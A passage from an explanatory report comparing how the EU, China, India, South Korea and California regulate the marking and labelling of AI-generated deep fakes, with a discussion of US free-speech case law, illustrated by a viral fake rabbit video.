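Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still have to disclose deep fakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For instance, a film with a digitally recreated actor doesn't need a large notice over the actor's face in every scene.

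The European Commission interprets the word "evidently" strictly and excludes content whose nature may be unclear to the audience. It looks at the style of the work, where people encounter it and what they expect there. For example, exaggeration suggests satire, and showing a work in a cinema suggests fiction. If a work is partly informative and partly creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

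A hoax therefore seldom qualifies for the lighter rule. The rabbit clip looked like security footage, was captioned as such, and appeared in a feed that also contains real animal videos. These features made the joke succeed, but they all count against the clip under the rule. If its maker had added something to show that it was fiction, the clip would have qualified, but it would have fooled far fewer people.

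A production company that used AI to make a film like *Propaganda*, the fake North Korean documentary, would therefore have to reveal the secret at the start. The law makes no exception for creators who promise to reveal it later. This is understandable, because a regulator can't distinguish an artist who planned a reveal from a hoaxer who only later claims to have planned one.

### Four clips under the EU rules

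The table assumes that each clip was made with a mainstream generator after the rules took effect. The rules don't require labels on deep fakes made before 2 August 2026, so the original rabbit clip, from July 2025, is exempt.

| Clip | Must the provider add a hidden mark? | Must the poster add a visible label? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits posted by a hobbyist | Yes | No |
| The same rabbits made and posted by a business | Yes | Yes |
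| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |
| A studio's mock documentary with lifelike AI scenes | Yes | Yes, but in a form that doesn't spoil it if the fiction is evident |

**The hobbyist's rabbits.** The clip is a deep fake, but the hobbyist isn't a deployer. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms that the labelling rule doesn't cover someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. This holds even if the clip gets 200 million views and the caption is a lie.

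The exemption ends when a person gains "an economic benefit on a regular basis". A monthly income from fake animal clips is regular, but one surprise payment for a viral clip probably isn't. Omar, the Egyptian who makes AI wildlife clips full time, would probably count as a professional if he earns from them. Living outside the EU wouldn't exempt him, because the guidelines cover people who foresee that Europeans will see their work, including those who post it on the open internet. The disclosure on his Instagram profile wouldn't be enough, because viewers see his clips without seeing his profile.

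The May draft of the guidelines (European Commission, 2026) had a narrower exemption. It would have required private people to label public deep fakes that might affect debate on matters of public interest, such as a fake of the local mayor made to criticise a policy. The final version omits that condition. The rabbits would have been exempt under either version, but the final one also exempts fakes that are more serious.

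A trampoline maker that generates and posts the rabbit clip has to label it, because the company is using AI for its trade. If the company hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency, the agency is the deployer.

A business that only reposts someone else's AI clip is not a deployer, according to the European Commission, though the Commission encourages it to keep viewers informed. This leaves a gap in the law, because harmless clips often become harmful when they are reposted. BNS Media, for example, put its logo and a Gordon's Bay caption on someone else's labelled clip of waves. Article 50 would probably not have covered this even in Europe, unless BNS Media had used AI to alter the clip. Consumer law might still apply to a company that used such a clip to sell something.

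The Commission lists the sphinx picture as an example of something that isn't a deep fake, since nobody will mistake it for a real event. Even an airline could use it in an advertisement without a label. The provider must still add the hidden mark, because that duty covers everything its system generates.

A studio that releases a mock documentary as a comedy, under a title and on a service that make the joke clear, can put the disclosure somewhere unobtrusive. If the studio then posts a convincing 20-second extract without context, the extract needs an ordinary label because the fiction is no longer evident. A student who makes the same film as a hobby doesn't need to label the film or the extract.

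The exemptions make most sense as limits on what the state should police, since fining people for fooling their relatives would intrude far into private life. But viewers of the hobbyist's clip are just as mistaken as viewers of the company's, and the EU relies on the provider's hidden mark and on platforms to inform the hobbyist's viewers.

The European Commission says that open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but that someone who releases only a component, such as a model, does not have to. A hobbyist can therefore build a generator at home from a downloaded model, make a benign hoax with no mark, and post it with no label, without either the hobbyist or the model's developer necessarily breaking the rule.

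### Platforms in Europe

Platforms that only host other people's clips have no duty under the AI Act to read marks or display labels. They also don't breach Article 50 if they strip the marks from uploads, as many did in the audits by Indicator and the Washington Post. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one measure they may adopt. This applies however the fake was made, so it could cover a film like the BBC's spaghetti harvest, which was made without AI. But the requirement concerns systemic risks, such as threats to elections, and a single hoax about a family of rabbits falls far short of that. A regulator would have to argue that many harmless fakes together create such a risk, and there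 is still little evidence that they do.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it leaves many details unspecified. Six independent experts wrote a voluntary code to fill them in, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which was published on 10 June 2026.

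Providers that sign it agree to mark pictures and video with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The experts concluded that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. Together, the marks and detectors should still work after content is compressed, cropped, screenshotted or filmed off a screen with another camera. Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum score for this. Signatories must show "low error rates", but for now they largely rely on their own tests, which authorities can review.

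The most useful commitment for an ordinary viewer requires signatories, by 2 February 2027, to make it easier to check a picture without knowing which company's generator made it. They can do this with a common way of sending a picture to the right detector, a public marker in the file that names the detector to use, a shared detector, or something equally good.

Providers may also offer users a button that adds a visible label, but the Code doesn't require it. According to the law firm Philip Lee, professional users who sign the Code's other section agree to mark deep fakes with a clear, proportionately sized EU icon.

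By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed. Of these, 103 signed the section on providers and 219 signed the section on professional users, including 56 that signed both. The European Commission names Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Most of the other signatories are far less well known, such as Greek news sites and a Belgian building association. Midjourney, xAI, Adobe and TikTok are not on the list.

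A company that hasn't signed the Code can comply with the law in other ways, but it will have to explain them and can expect more questions from regulators. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and the Code is too new for anyone to have shown that it has changed what viewers see.

### China

China has gone further than the EU by giving duties to everyone involved in producing and distributing AI-generated content. In March 2025, its internet regulator and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025.

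Providers whose services could confuse the public must add a label that people can see or hear, and must record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-made and which service made it. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. An accompanying national standard requires the label text on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. On a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds, which is a quarter of the rabbit video's length.

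A user can ask for a picture without a visible label. The provider may supply it if it has told the user about their own duty to label and keeps a record of the request for at least six months. This is a sensible arrangement for film-makers, and the record gives the police a lead if an unlabelled fake causes trouble. However, the provider also has to keep records of people who did nothing wrong.

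Anyone who publishes AI content online must declare it, and the Measures have no exemption for hobbyists. Platforms must then check each file. The notice they add depends on what they find:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user has declared AI use, the platform says the content may be AI-made.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-made.

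These grades of certainty are more accurate than a single label, though viewers may not notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected". The system would have suited the rabbit clip because it doesn't rely only on the poster's honesty. People may still not read what is on the screen, as happened with the Nansha Bridge video in July 2026. A label also doesn't excuse a false alarm. The authorities detained the publisher of the Chongqing bridge video even though it was labelled.

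### India, South Korea and California

**India's** amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover synthetic pictures, video and sound that appear real and show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. A realistic synthetic video of rabbits on a trampoline is covered because it shows an event. The rules exclude routine, good-faith editing.

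Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical measures, and label synthetic uploads. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, which would have ruined many harmless pictures, but the government dropped that requirement.

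The Indian rules also come closest to requiring refusals. They require services to prevent users from making unlawful synthetic content, and one of their examples is content that misrepresents an event as having occurred in a way likely to deceive. On its own, that description fits the rabbit hoax, but it appears in a list of content that breaks existing law, so a harmless joke is probably allowed. A cautious company might still block it, because a service that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

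South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to disclose that its output is AI-made. If a picture, sound or video is hard to tell from reality, users must be able to recognise the disclosure clearly, though the rule is lighter for artistic and creative works.

The duty falls on companies that supply AI products and services. Government guidance says that people who only use a generator to make their own content, including professional film-makers, are users and have no duty under the Act. In Europe, by contrast, the visible label is mainly the responsibility of the professional who posts the content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

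**California** passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same as the EU's. The Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden information in pictures, video and sound, including the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation. They must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible mark.

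A hoaxer can decline the visible mark because it is optional. The amendment therefore also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for standard provenance data in uploaded files, let users see it, and avoid knowingly stripping it out. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers attach such data to real photographs. Of all these laws, California's does the most to preserve provenance data as a file passes from the generator to the viewer, but it requires nothing of the person posting it.

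### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment would limit an American state's power to ban harmless hoaxes, because it protects many false statements from government punishment. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

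Four of the six justices, led by Anthony Kennedy, held that falsity alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. The government can punish lies that do recognised kinds of harm, such as fraud, defamation and perjury. But they saw no clear limit to its power if it could punish any lie it disliked. They thought the usual remedy for a false statement was a true one, and suggested a public database of medal winners. Fact-checkers provided a similar remedy for the rabbit clip.

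Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a less demanding test, which weighs the harm a law prevents against the speech it restricts. Breyer pointed out that some lies are useful because they spare people embarrassment or preserve a child's innocence. He thought a narrower law, aimed at lies that cause specific harm, might survive. In 2013 Congress passed one that covers only people who lie about medals to gain money or another tangible benefit.

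A ban on posting fake rabbit videos would almost certainly fail either test. The clip cost nobody money and damaged nobody's reputation. A company that used a fake clip to mislead buyers about its trampolines would have much less protection, since the government can restrict misleading advertising. Someone who sends the police to look for an invented intruder can also be prosecuted for making a false report.

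American bans on hoaxes tend to be narrow. An older Federal Communications Commission rule forbids radio and television stations to broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe, but only if the station knows the information is false, could foresee that broadcasting it would cause substantial public harm, and does cause such harm. A hoax about a spaghetti harvest wouldn't break the rule, and the rule doesn't apply to social media.

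Courts have treated state laws on political deepfakes with similar suspicion. In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged two California laws after posting a fake campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. One law restricted deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of that law in October. The required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video and ruined the joke.

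In August 2025, Mendez ruled that this law violated the First Amendment. He also struck down the other law, which would have made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post.

Minnesota's election deepfake law fared better early on, but only on procedural grounds. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, partly because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so faced little risk of prosecution. The ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

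These cases concern political speech, which courts protect most strongly, so they don't directly decide whether a state could require labels on animal videos. A state would still have trouble defending such a requirement, because it usually has to point to a harm that its rule prevents, and a fake video of a rabbit does less harm than one of a candidate. California's marking law is more likely to survive a challenge, since it requires companies to attach facts about their products and doesn't stop anyone from posting. But a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak.

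### Who has to act under each system

The table shows what each law asks when someone generates the rabbits and posts them without a label.

| | Provider | Poster | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a way to check it | Label the clip, but only if acting professionally | Nothing under the AI Act; the largest must reduce systemic risks under another law |
| China | Add a visible label and metadata | Declare the AI content | Check the file and add a notice |
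| India | Add a visible label and, where feasible, metadata | Declare the AI content on large networks | Check the declaration and add a label |
| South Korea | Tell users clearly that the clip is AI-made | Nothing under the AI Basic Act | Nothing, unless it supplies the AI tool |
| California | Add a hidden disclosure, and offer a detector and an optional visible mark | Nothing under the AI Transparency Act | From 2027, keep provenance data and let users see it |

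None of these laws, except possibly India's, requires a provider to refuse to generate the rabbits or to find out what the picture is for. The picture gets the same mark whether the user wants a storyboard or wants to fool a sister. Providers therefore avoid the guesswork about intentions that makes filters so unreliable.

A provider can meet most of the requirements for hidden labels everywhere with one combination of signed metadata and a watermark, adjusted to include the fields that China specifies. Visible labels are harder to standardise. Labelling every realistic picture would suit the Chinese and Indian rules, but it would force a Californian film-maker to carry a label that California leaves optional. Varying the visible label by country is also difficult because clips cross borders. A hobbyist in Lyon can lawfully post a video of rabbits without a visible label, and a viewer in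 Mumbai may see it an hour later. Whether that viewer is told the video is generated will then depend on whether the platform reads the hidden label.
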